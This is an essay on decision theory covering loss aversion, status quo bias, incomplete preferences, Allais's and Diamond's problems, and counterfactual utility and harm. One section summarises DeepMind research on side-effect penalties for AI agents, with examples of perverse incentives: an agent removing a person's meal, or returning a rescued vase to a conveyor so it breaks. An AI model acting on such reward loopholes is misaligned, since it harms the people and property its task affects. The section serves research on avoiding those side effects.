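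Some economists suspected that people were only bargaining out of habit, asking high and offering low, and would stop once they had experience in a real market. An experiment at Cornell tested this. Students first traded tokens whose cash value the experimenters had told them, and the number of trades differed from the prediction by at most one, which showed that they understood how to trade. Then 22 of them received mugs. The experimenters handed these out without regard to who liked mugs, so about half, or 11, should have been traded in each round. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades, with no sign that the students were learning to trade mugs.

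Owning something doesn't seem to make it more appealing. In a study by George Loewenstein and Kahneman, half the students in a class received pens and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. Those with pens rated pens no more highly than the others did. Yet when everyone could choose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the pen owners chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. Both groups rated the hypothetical state of having a pen about the same, but giving up a pen counted for more than getting one.

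In 1991, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a model in which people value outcomes as changes from a reference point, such as the status quo, rather than as final states. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, an asymmetry known as loss aversion. For moderate sums of money, they weigh about twice as much.

In one of their questions, the reference point was a job that participants could not keep. Participants imagined that a training job was ending and that they had to choose between two new jobs. One offered limited contact with other people and a 20-minute commute. The other was moderately sociable and had a 60-minute commute. When the training job had been isolated with a 10-minute commute, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. When it had been very sociable with an 80-minute commute, only 33% did.

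Loss aversion explains the reversal. Compared with the isolated training job, both new jobs have a longer commute, so the difference between 20 and 60 minutes is a difference between two losses and weighs heavily. Compared with the sociable training job, both offer less company, so the difference in company weighs heavily instead. Nobody could return to the training job, so it affected the choice only as a point of comparison.

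### Ann counts her losses double

Suppose Ann has learned more about the new firm, and her credence that it is thriving is now 0.7. Moving is then worth 62, against 55 for staying, so she should move. We can do the same calculation with gains and losses. If r is the utility of the reference point, the value of an act is:

V(act) = the sum, over all states, of credence(state) × v(utility of the outcome − r)

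where v(x) = x for a gain and v(x) = λx for a loss. The coefficient λ is the extra weight on losses.

Ann's present job is the reference point, so r is 55 and staying is worth zero by definition. Moving offers a 0.7 chance of gaining 80 − 55 = 25 and a 0.3 chance of losing 55 − 20 = 35, which is an expected gain of 17.5 and an expected loss of 10.5. If λ is 1, moving is worth 17.5 − 10.5 = 7, the difference between 62 and 55, so she moves. If λ is 2, losses count double and moving is worth 17.5 − 21 = −3.5, so she stays, even though the states and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

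She would change her mind at λ = 17.5/10.5, or about 1.67, and researchers disagree about whether people's λ is above or below that figure. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. A smaller meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) found a mean of 1.31. Moving is worth −3.0 to her if λ is 1.955 and 3.7 if it is 1.31. The larger meta-analysis deserves more weight as a summary of published work, but an average across experiments is a poor guide to how one person will make a career decision.

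Now suppose Ann's firm makes everyone redundant and offers them their jobs back the same afternoon. She again has to choose between the old job and the new one. If being unemployed is worth 10 to her and she now treats it as her reference point, no outcome is a loss. Moving is worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52 and going back is worth 45, so she moves. The redundancy has put her in the position of the choosers instead of the sellers.

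The two roles of the status quo can also conflict. In the earlier rumour, Ann's firm has a one in four chance of closing, which would leave her with an outcome worth 10. If her reference point is still her job as it is today, staying risks a loss of 45. With losses counted double, staying is worth −22.5 and moving is worth −3.5, so loss aversion gives her a reason to leave.

Whether counting losses double is a mistake depends on what Ann's utilities already include. If she would be miserable at a struggling firm because of the job she gave up, and the 20 leaves this out, the table is incomplete. Replacing the 20 with −15 gives moving an expected utility of 51.5, which is 3.5 below staying, so ordinary expected utility theory can reproduce her choice. But if the 20 already includes her misery, doubling the loss counts it twice. The same is true if she worked out her utilities by considering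 gambles, as Ramsey proposed, because her answers would already have reflected any reluctance to risk a loss. And if the feeling would pass in a month, −15 misrepresents the years that follow. The experiments show only that people weigh losses more heavily when they choose, which leaves open how bad the losses turn out to be.

### When neither option is better

Ann has had a precise credence so far. The economist Truman Bewley wanted a theory for people who don't have one. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), first circulated in 1986, drops completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Bewley's agent has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them.

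If Ann can say only that the firm's chance of thriving is between 0.4 and 0.75, moving is worth between 44 and 65. Staying is worth 55, which lies inside that range, so she prefers neither. She is not indifferent, however. If she were, a small pay rise at her present firm would make her prefer to stay, but raising the value of staying from 55 to 56 leaves it inside the range, so she still has no preference.

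The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases of incomplete preferences by whether and how an agent could resolve them. The agent may have a preference that she would find by thinking harder, in which case she should do so before relying on any rule for incomplete preferences. There may instead be several ways she could reasonably make up her mind. Or she may be unable to make it up at all, as someone might be if asked to choose between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances.

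Under Bewley's inertia rule, an agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. Ann therefore stays in her old job. Had she already been at the new firm with the same beliefs, she would have stayed there too. Loss aversion can also keep people where they are, but by lowering the value of leaving. Inertia determines what the agent does when its values don't settle the choice, without changing those values.

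Bewley argues that this explains some ordinary behaviour, such as how seldom people bet when they disagree. Suppose a colleague puts the new firm's chance of thriving between 0.6 and 0.9. Her range overlaps with Ann's, so no odds are attractive to both of them. They would bet only if one's range lay entirely above the other's. Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is compatible with rationality but not required by it. Moving would be just as rational for Ann, since she doesn't prefer to stay.

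He also had to define the status quo for a person who has plans. He answers that rejecting a new alternative means carrying on with existing plans, so if Ann had arranged to retire next year, retiring would be part of her status quo.

### How the path decides

Suppose Ann is doing temporary work and would definitely prefer either permanent job, but can't rank the two jobs against each other. What happens next depends on which firm calls first:

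- The old firm offers her a job. She accepts, and when the new firm makes its offer, she turns it down.
- The new firm offers her a job. She accepts, and when the old firm makes its offer, she turns it down.

Her beliefs and values are the same in both cases, and she receives the same two offers, but she ends up with different outcomes. This may look like an inconsistency that others could exploit. The standard example of exploitation is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. The collector starts with A and pays ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, first to C, then to B, then back to A. She now has the same stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

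A money pump requires a series of trades that leads back to the start. Ann moves only to things she definitely prefers, and since these preferences are transitive, no series of such moves can return her to a job she has left or take her to a worse one. She would be exposed if she swapped freely whenever she had no preference, because she could then give up the old job plus a bonus for the new job, and later give up the new job for the old one without the bonus. She would have no objection to either swap but would end up worse off, and inertia prevents this by keeping her from making the first swap.

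Other rules would also protect Ann from exploitation. She could swap freely but remember what she had given up and refuse anything worse. So the threat of exploitation doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences has to favour the status quo. Bewley also notes that inertia keeps choices consistent only when the agent will carry them out, so hypothetical choices could still be highly intransitive. For example, Ann can't use inertia to say which job she would take if she had neither and both firms made her an offer at once.

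### A committee inside the agent

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth bases a more general claim on agents like this. He imagines an agent that has either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza and never trades it for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent. If one topping had a higher utility, the agent would trade for it, and if both had the same utility, the agent would be willing to trade either way.

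Wentworth models the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and a trade goes ahead only if neither of them loses by it. We can treat Ann the same way, with one member for job security and another for career prospects:

| Job | Security | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary work | 2 | 2 |
| Old job | 8 | 4 |
| New job | 4 | 8 |

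Both members approve of leaving temporary work for either job, but whichever job she has, one of them vetoes swapping it for the other. Wentworth argues that a committee in which each member has a veto can represent any preferences without cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members if there are finitely many options. Bewley's agent has the same structure, with one member for each probability distribution in the set.

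Some preferences depend on the past. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. He splits "New York" into two states according to where the traveller came from. As with Broome's redescription of Maurice's holiday, this creates two states that nobody can offer as a choice. Wentworth thinks financial markets work this way. Traders' wealth depends on the market's past, and it affects what the market does next even when prices return to where they were. A market can therefore be impossible to exploit without having a utility function of its own. He suggests that people may also be more like committees than single maximisers.

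One commenter on the post objects that people who talk about subagents in the mind usually mean more than incomplete preferences without cycles. Wentworth grants that behaving like a committee differs from containing one. He conjectures that evolution would tend to produce real committees, because a committee can change its members without developing cyclic preferences that waste resources, while most other designs can't. This conjecture would have to be tested on brains or trained networks. His argument for the committee model also doesn't cover uncertainty, which he calls a wide-open problem.

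Another objection is that path-dependent preferences lead to missed opportunities. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition eliminates systems that others can drain of resources, but gives systems no similar reason to avoid path-dependent preferences. The other replies that an optimising system has an obvious reason to avoid such preferences, since they would make it pass up things it could have had for free.

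Suppose one change at work would add 3 to Ann's prospects and take 1 from her security, and a later one would add 3 to her security and take 1 from her prospects. Her committee rejects each change when it comes up, though together they would have raised both scores by 2. The members could have avoided this by agreeing in advance to accept any change that raises the sum of the two scores. But an agent that follows such an agreement maximises that sum, so its preferences are complete. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post by Wentworth and David Lorell, makes a similar argument and revises Wentworth's earlier claim.

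The objection succeeds against an agent that can foresee such pairs of offers and bind itself. Ann would still have to set a rate of exchange between security and prospects, and if she can't compare the two, any rate she picks will be partly arbitrary. Inertia prevents her from ending up with something worse than she had, but she may still miss gains that were available to her.

### The reversal test

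An observer can't easily tell whether someone who always sticks with the status quo is biased, has incomplete preferences or has good reasons. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to find out in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which is mainly about whether it would be good to enhance human intelligence. The test applies to someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad. If they think that decreasing it would be bad too, they must think that the present level is at or near the best possible one. That would be a surprising coincidence for most quantities, so they need to explain why it is true. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

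Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey of Californian electricity customers that came close to running this test on real people. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and each group ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including its own. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% put their present service first, and only 5.7% wanted the other group's service with a 30% cut in rates. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% put their own service first, and only 5.8% wanted the reliable service with a 30% increase. The groups had similar incomes and electricity use, so it is unlikely that so many people in both happened to have the service that suited them best.

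Bostrom and Ord discuss several respectable explanations for failing the test. The present level may be an optimum because something has adjusted to it. People with frequent power cuts, for example, may have bought candles and learned to cope, a possibility that Kahneman and colleagues can't rule out. Change can also be disruptive, so Ann might keep whichever job she has without being biased. If the upheaval of switching reduces the value of a move by 10, moving to the new firm is worth 62 − 10 = 52, so she stays in her current job at 55. If she were already at the new firm, going back would be worth 55 − 10 = 45, so she would stay there at 62.

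Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with transition costs. Suppose a chemical is about to get into the water supply and lower everyone's intelligence, and people can offset the drop with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would think it right to use the treatment. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless people reverse the treatment. Someone who would let it rise accepts both the higher level and the cost of adjusting to it, so they can't easily cite that cost as a reason to reject the same increase today.

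Attachment is a different kind of reason. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, people have reason to keep it even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Few people would exchange a friend for a slightly more amusing one. If he is right, the status quo can legitimately affect how an agent values the alternatives, and an agent who rejects changes in both directions may be reasonable. His argument could apply to Ann if she has spent twenty years with the same colleagues. It is much less convincing for a mug received a few minutes ago or a particular number of power cuts a year.

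The test also can't distinguish bias from Bewley's inertia, since an agent with incomplete preferences would fail it too. Small improvements to the alternative may help to distinguish incomplete preferences from a modest attachment to the present. If Ann changed her mind when the new firm raised its offer slightly, she was already close to a preference. If she still couldn't choose after several small increases, incomplete preferences would be a better explanation.

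### Baselines for an artificial agent

People usually acquire a reference point without choosing it. Researchers who wanted to stop artificial agents from causing damage had to specify one. An agent with a reward for fetching a parcel may knock over whatever is in its way, because nobody thought to include those things in the reward. One proposal was to subtract a penalty for side effects:

score = task reward − weight × difference between the current state and a baseline state

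In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*:

- **Starting state.** The baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step, and then done nothing.

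The first two baselines correspond to the two meanings of "status quo", the present state and the future that follows if the agent doesn't intervene. They differ when the world changes by itself. In one simulated example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. Under the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a side effect, so the agent has an incentive to take the person's meal away. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

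In another example, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive. Once the vase is safely on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the baseline contains an intact vase and the agent gains nothing by breaking it. But an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt hasn't broken it yet, so the penalty must also account for what would happen later if the agent did nothing more.

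All three baselines require a choice, and the last two also require a definition of doing nothing. Doing nothing is easy to define for a robot standing in a warehouse, but harder for a car halfway round a bend, which would leave the road if nothing steered it. Krakovna and colleagues later described a problem specific to the stepwise version. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will blow in and smash a vase. The robot incurs a penalty for opening the door, because doing so would lead to the broken vase. But once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the robot has no incentive to close the door. The plain inaction baseline would still give the robot that incentive, because the door would have stayed shut if the robot had never acted.

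## When the value of an outcome depends on what could have been

A penalty for side effects makes the score of an actual state depend on a state that never came about. People's values seem to depend on such states too. For example, the same job at a struggling firm may be worth 20 to Ann in one decision and 30 in another, because her regret at having given up a safe job depends on what else she could have chosen. Two well-known problems show how this dependence conflicts with expected utility theory.

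### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published the first of them in 1953. Bradley and Stefánsson use a simplified version with four lotteries. In each, the organiser draws one of 100 tickets at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | £0 | £2500 | £2400 |
| **L2** | £2400 | £2400 | £2400 |
| **L3** | £0 | £2500 | £0 |
| **L4** | £2400 | £2400 | £0 |

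People choose between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4. In repeated experiments, they have tended to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No utility function can produce both preferences:

- If L2 is better than L1, then 100u(£2400) > u(£0) + 33u(£2500) + 66u(£2400). Subtracting 66u(£2400) from both sides leaves 34u(£2400) > u(£0) + 33u(£2500).
- If L3 is better than L4, then u(£0) + 33u(£2500) + 66u(£0) > 34u(£2400) + 66u(£0). Subtracting 66u(£0) leaves u(£0) + 33u(£2500) > 34u(£2400).

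These two results contradict each other, whatever the three amounts are worth to the agent.

A common explanation is regret. Someone who chooses L1 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a guaranteed £2400. L3 has 67 losing tickets, but 66 of them would also have lost with L4. Someone who loses with L3 can therefore tell herself that she would probably have won nothing with L4 either.

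Savage had these preferences at first. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount how Allais put two choices of this kind to him over lunch at a Paris symposium in May 1952. Savage's answers violated an axiom of the theory he was presenting there. He later wrote that he still felt drawn to his original answers, but that after looking at the gambles in another way he had reversed one preference and so corrected an error. Dietrich and colleagues consider this a coherent way for a person to revise his own preferences, but deny that it entitles behavioural economists to treat other people's choices as errors.

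### One kidney and two patients

The economist Peter Diamond described a related problem in 1967. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, whom we can call Beth and Carl. They need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people would rather toss a fair coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Beth gets the kidney" and "Carl gets the kidney", expected utility theory requires this preference to satisfy two conditions:

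u(Beth) < 0.5 × u(Beth) + 0.5 × u(Carl)

u(Carl) < 0.5 × u(Beth) + 0.5 × u(Carl)

That is impossible, because the average of two numbers can't be greater than both of them.

The philosopher Lara Buchak explains Allais's pattern by risk aversion instead of regret, and her theory adds a function for an agent's attitude to risk. Bradley and Stefánsson object that the theory cannot accommodate the kidney example, because it implies that a lottery is never worth more than its best prize. They think Allais's pattern and the kidney example both show that the value of what happened can depend on what could have happened.

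### Separability and actualism

Together, these preferences violate separability, which requires an agent comparing two options to ignore any state in which both have the same consequence. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. Without those tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4, so the agent should make the same choice both times.

The kidney has four possible arrangements:

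| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair toss** | Beth | Carl |
| **Beth regardless** | Beth | Beth |
| **Reversed toss** | Carl | Beth |
| **Carl regardless** | Carl | Carl |

Someone who cares about fairness prefers the fair toss to "Beth regardless". The two differ only on tails, where the fair toss gives the kidney to Carl instead of Beth. "Carl regardless" differs from the reversed toss in the same way. By separability, she should prefer "Carl regardless" to the reversed toss. But the reversed toss is just as fair as the original, so she has the opposite preference.

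The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability in 1952 by pointing out that heads and tails can't both come up. He saw no reason why a choice between two prizes for heads should depend on the prizes for tails. Broome later asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Both arguments rely on what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters.

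An agent can satisfy either actualism or separability without satisfying the other. Suppose a coin has landed heads, and a person still thinks it good that Carl would have received the kidney on tails. If she gives this the same value whoever gets the kidney on heads, she satisfies separability but not actualism.

Conversely, separability can fail for an actualist. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and a contestant is an actualist because she cares only about whether she actually wins it. If she learns that she would win by opening the left box, she also learns that she would lose by opening the right one. So how much she welcomes one piece of news depends on whether she has already heard the other. Samuelson's argument therefore wouldn't establish separability even if it established actualism.

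### Worlds that record what would have happened

Jeffrey's theory doesn't require separability, because one act may make a good state more probable than another act. That alone doesn't explain Diamond's preference, since the desirability of tossing the coin would still be an average of how desirable it is for Beth to get the kidney and how desirable it is for Carl to get it. Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by extending the theory to counterfactual prospects, such as "if the coin had landed tails, Carl would have got the kidney".

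In their model, the basic possibility is a list of worlds instead of a single world:

⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩

Here w is the actual world, and each other world in the list is the one that is or would be actual under a particular supposition. A selection function determines which lists are possible. An ordinary prospect, such as "Beth gets the kidney", depends only on the first entry, while a counterfactual prospect depends on one of the others.

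The agent has a credence and a utility for each list, and the formula for desirability is the same as before, with lists in place of worlds. She can combine these prospects with "and", "or" and "not", as she can ordinary ones, so Bolker's axioms and theorem apply unchanged.

We can represent Diamond's preference with six lists. Suppose saving a patient is worth 100 if the other patient would have got the kidney had the coin landed the other way, and 90 otherwise.

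| Arrangement | Coin | Gets the kidney | Would have got it on the other result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair toss** | Heads | Beth | Carl | 100 |
| **Fair toss** | Tails | Carl | Beth | 100 |
| **Beth regardless** | Heads | Beth | Beth | 90 |
| **Beth regardless** | Tails | Beth | Beth | 90 |
| **Carl regardless** | Heads | Carl | Carl | 90 |
| **Carl regardless** | Tails | Carl | Carl | 90 |

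The fair toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, while each of the other arrangements is worth 90. The preference is now consistent because "Beth gets the kidney" no longer has a single value. If the coin lands heads, she gets it under both the fair toss and "Beth regardless", but the two arrangements differ in what would have happened on tails. Allais's preference works in a similar way, because winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the rejected option would have guaranteed a prize.

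This simple version assumes conditional excluded middle, because each list contains exactly one world for each supposition. Bradley and Stefánsson mention a more general version that doesn't make this assumption.

They also work out what has to be added to Jeffrey's theory to get expected utility theory back. Given centering, two conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Actualism about prospects.** The desirability of something that is the case doesn't depend on what would have been the case under a supposition incompatible with it.
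- **Independence of facts and counterfactuals.** What is the case provides no evidence about what would have been the case under such a supposition.

The independence condition seems far too strong. A contestant who opens one box and finds it empty learns that she would have found the prize in the other. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility.

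The box example is the weaker part of Bradley and Stefánsson's case. A follower of Savage can treat the location of the prize as the state, since it doesn't depend on which box the contestant opens, and calculate expected utilities as usual. Bradley and Stefánsson require the formula to hold however we divide up the possibilities, which is more than Savage needs. They concede that restricting the formula to complete descriptions would narrow the scope of their results, though they think the restricted version would still be too demanding. The kidney example is harder for a follower of Savage, because no choice of states makes the fair toss better than both alternatives as long as there are only two outcomes.

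### Redescribing the outcomes

Broome's solution is to distinguish more outcomes. If fairness matters, then "Beth gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Beth gets the kidney without one". If the first has a utility of 100 and the second 90, ordinary expected utility theory recommends the toss. Likewise, "nothing, after turning down a certain £2400" can be a different outcome from "nothing". This is compatible with actualism, because the fair toss and the regret about turning down the money actually happen.

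Bradley and Stefánsson object that calling an outcome fair doesn't explain what makes it fair, whereas in their lists, its fairness depends on what would have happened on tails. They add that redescription treats regret and fairness as unrelated, and that without some restriction it could justify any choice, as with Maurice's holiday. Redescription also fits badly with Savage's theory, as Broome recognised. Savage's agent would have to rank a constant act in which Beth gets the kidney after a fair toss however the coin lands, but a toss that gives her the kidney either way isn't fair.

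Another case shows how close the two approaches are. Suppose the coin lands heads and Beth gets the kidney, but the surgeon would have given it to her on tails as well. Everyone saw what they would have seen if the toss had been fair, yet Carl never had a chance. An actualist can say that the surgeon's intention, which is an actual fact, was bad, but it was bad because of what it would have led the surgeon to do on tails. Redescribing the outcomes is enough to calculate which arrangement to choose, but the counterfactual account better explains why the outcomes differ in value.

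In *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation*, Stefansson (2014) used the same extension of Jeffrey's theory to build an ethical theory he calls Modal Consequentialism. He argues that it fits some firmly held moral intuitions better than theories on which only actual outcomes matter, such as classical utilitarianism.

### Putting a number on regret

In 1982, the economist David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published versions of regret theory. In these, an option's value depends on its own payoff and on what the rejected option would have paid. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use Bell's formula for two options:

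value = payoff + 1 − exp(−λ × (payoff − the other option's payoff))

The part after the first plus sign is positive if the agent chose the better option and negative if she chose the worse one. Regret grows much faster than the corresponding pleasure, at a rate set by λ.

They apply the formula to another version of Allais's problem, from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. If λ is 0.003 and the gambles are independent, the certain $3,000 has a value of about 2,985 and the 80% chance of $4,000 about 1,580, while the 20% chance of $4,000 has a value of about −820 and the 25% chance of $3,000 about −23,700. Both rankings match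 what most people chose.

At this λ, winning nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000 feels as bad as losing more than $160,000. Even at the smallest λ that fits both choices, about 0.0023, it feels as bad as losing over $10,000. The formula shows that regret could produce the pattern, but these values of λ aren't believable estimates of how much regret people feel.

Bell's explanation also relies on the gambles being independent. In the lotteries with 100 tickets, a single draw determines what every option pays. On ticket 1, L2 and L4 would both have paid £2400. On tickets 35–100, the two options in each pair pay the same, so there is nothing to regret. Bell's formula therefore gives L2 the same advantage over L1 as it gives L4 over L3, and it can't explain why people prefer L2 but not L4. For these lotteries, the regret has to depend on something else, such as having turned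 down a guaranteed prize.

### Counterfactual utility and harm

Statisticians have recently discussed a more general form of the same idea. A patient has a potential outcome under each available treatment, but doctors observe only one of them. A standard utility depends on the chosen treatment and its outcome, whereas a counterfactual utility depends on the potential outcomes of all the treatments.

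The main motivation is the medical principle "first, do no harm". Suppose a doctor is considering switching from an old treatment to a new one. She scores the switch +0.5 for a patient it would save and −1 for a patient it would kill. She scores it zero for patients who would live with either treatment or die with either. These weights resemble loss aversion, but the reference point is what would have happened to the same patient under the old treatment.

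*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm of an action as the expected utility lost compared with a default action, counting only the cases where the default would have been better. It describes two treatments with the same average effect, one that harms nobody and one that kills 10% of patients who would have recovered without it. A doctor who looks only at average effects can't distinguish between them, but one who wants to avoid harm would choose the first.

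Comparison with a default can miss some harms. Suppose a robber takes a traveller's wallet just before a second robber would have taken it. The traveller is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet the first robber seems to have harmed him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm by what caused the bad outcome. Apart from its use of a default level of utility, this definition differs from the simple comparison only when the victim would have been equally well off under the alternative.

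### Two guns

Weighting harm more heavily than benefit can lead to strange recommendations. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider someone who has to play one of two games, with survival chances of 5/6 and 6/7. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes these as a gun with six chambers and a gun with seven, each loaded with one bullet. The player spins the cylinder before firing. If the results for the two guns are independent, the doctor's scores give the following values for switching from six chambers to seven:

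| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Chance | Score | Chance × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 | +3/42 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 | −5/42 |

The total is −2/42, or −1/21, so the player should keep the gun that is more likely to kill him.

Gelman and Mikhaeil blame the assumption that each player has a fixed outcome with each gun. The result depends on the spin, so no player is the kind of person whom the seven-chamber gun would kill. Switching raises every player's chance of survival by 1/42. They propose calculating each person's chance of survival under each option before applying the unequal weights. Because everyone's chance improves, switching scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

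They contrast the guns with two antidotes for a snakebite. The old antidote fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the new one for the 1/7 with a different, independent condition. The chances are the same as with the guns, but now 5/42 of patients really are people whom the old antidote would save and the new one would kill. Someone who takes "do no harm" seriously might keep the old antidote, even though more patients would die.

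Whether there is a fact about what would have happened if the player had fired the other gun depends on the earlier dispute about conditional excluded middle. Even if there is, it might not justify the unequal weights. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. The numbers determine which customers it would lose in each case, but they are unrelated to anything the company cares about, so it could sensibly treat the losses as random. On this view, unequal weights make sense only if it matters who would have been harmed.

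### Bail and the axioms

Koch and colleagues reply that the recommendation seems absurd because of the setting, and they apply the same numbers to a judge's decision about bail. If she releases arrestees without conditions, 5/6 of them avoid rearrest before trial. If she imposes cash bail, 6/7 do. If we again assume independence, bail prevents rearrest for 1/7 of arrestees, about 14%, and causes it for 5/42, about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent a crime could reasonably release them. She favors release by 5/42 to 3/42, the same margin as with the guns.

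The example shows that unequal weights can be reasonable, but it isn't clear that the judge needs a counterfactual utility. She could instead treat bail as a burden on everyone she imposes it on. Koch and colleagues note that a standard utility that gives this burden enough weight would also recommend the option with the lower success rate. The standard utility counts the burden of bail on every arrestee, while the counterfactual one gives extra weight only to the arrestees whom bail turns into reoffenders.

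Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if her preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness rules out gaps in her preferences, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that if she prefers lottery p to lottery q, she still does after each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Continuity requires that if she prefers p to q and q to r, she prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and prefers q to some other mixture of p and r.

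Koch and colleagues apply the theorem to lotteries over complete records. A record contains the decision, its outcome and the outcomes the other decisions would have had. An agent with a counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms over these records, although she may violate them over realised outcomes alone.

Allais's pattern illustrates the difference. If only payments count, a 25% chance of $3,000 is a certain $3,000 mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, and a 20% chance of $4,000 is an 80% chance of $4,000 mixed in the same way. By the independence axiom, this mixing shouldn't change the agent's preference between the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000. But if the records also include which gamble the agent chose and what the other would have paid, the added parts differ between the gambles, so the axiom doesn't apply.

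This is Broome's redescription in mathematical form, and it has a similar drawback. The agent must rank records that nobody could offer her as alternatives. She has to evaluate policies that choose treatments by looking up both of a patient's potential outcomes, and compare the same policy in populations that respond to it differently. Koch and colleagues say that some of these comparisons are realistic, as when a budget covers only one of two cities. They need comparisons across populations because choices within a single population leave the utility partly undetermined. Adding any amount that depends only on a patient's potential outcomes would not change which treatment is best.

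The theorem answers the charge that counterfactual utilities are formally incoherent, but it doesn't show that they are sensible. In a blog post also called *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Gelman says that he doesn't see their appeal and has never thought that regret makes sense as a concept in decision theory.

Koch and colleagues also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, because a table of scores for life and death doesn't determine how to score probabilities of survival. Writing p₀ and p₁ for the chances of survival under the old and new options, they compare two rules for switching:

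- The switch scores 0.5 if p₁ is greater than p₀, −1 if it is smaller and 0 if they are equal.
- The switch scores 0.5 × (1 − p₀) × p₁ − p₀ × (1 − p₁).

Both rules give the original scores when every chance is 0 or 1. For the guns, the first rule recommends the switch, while the second gives −1/21 again. So the remedy is incomplete. But that is little reason to keep the six-chamber gun, since the second rule restores the comparison that Gelman and Mikhaeil wanted to exclude.

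### Three treatments for tuberculosis

With three options, preferences based on harm can form a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example in which patients with latent tuberculosis can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. The paper ranks the possible outcomes from 1 to 6, where 6 is best.

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
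|---|---|---|
| **None** | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| **Strong** | Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics (2), for 1/2 | Cured with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| **Weak** | Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3), for 5/6 | Cured without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half, so she switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for at least two thirds of patients, so most are worse off than if she had not treated them. These minimum shares hold however the patients' potential outcomes are correlated.

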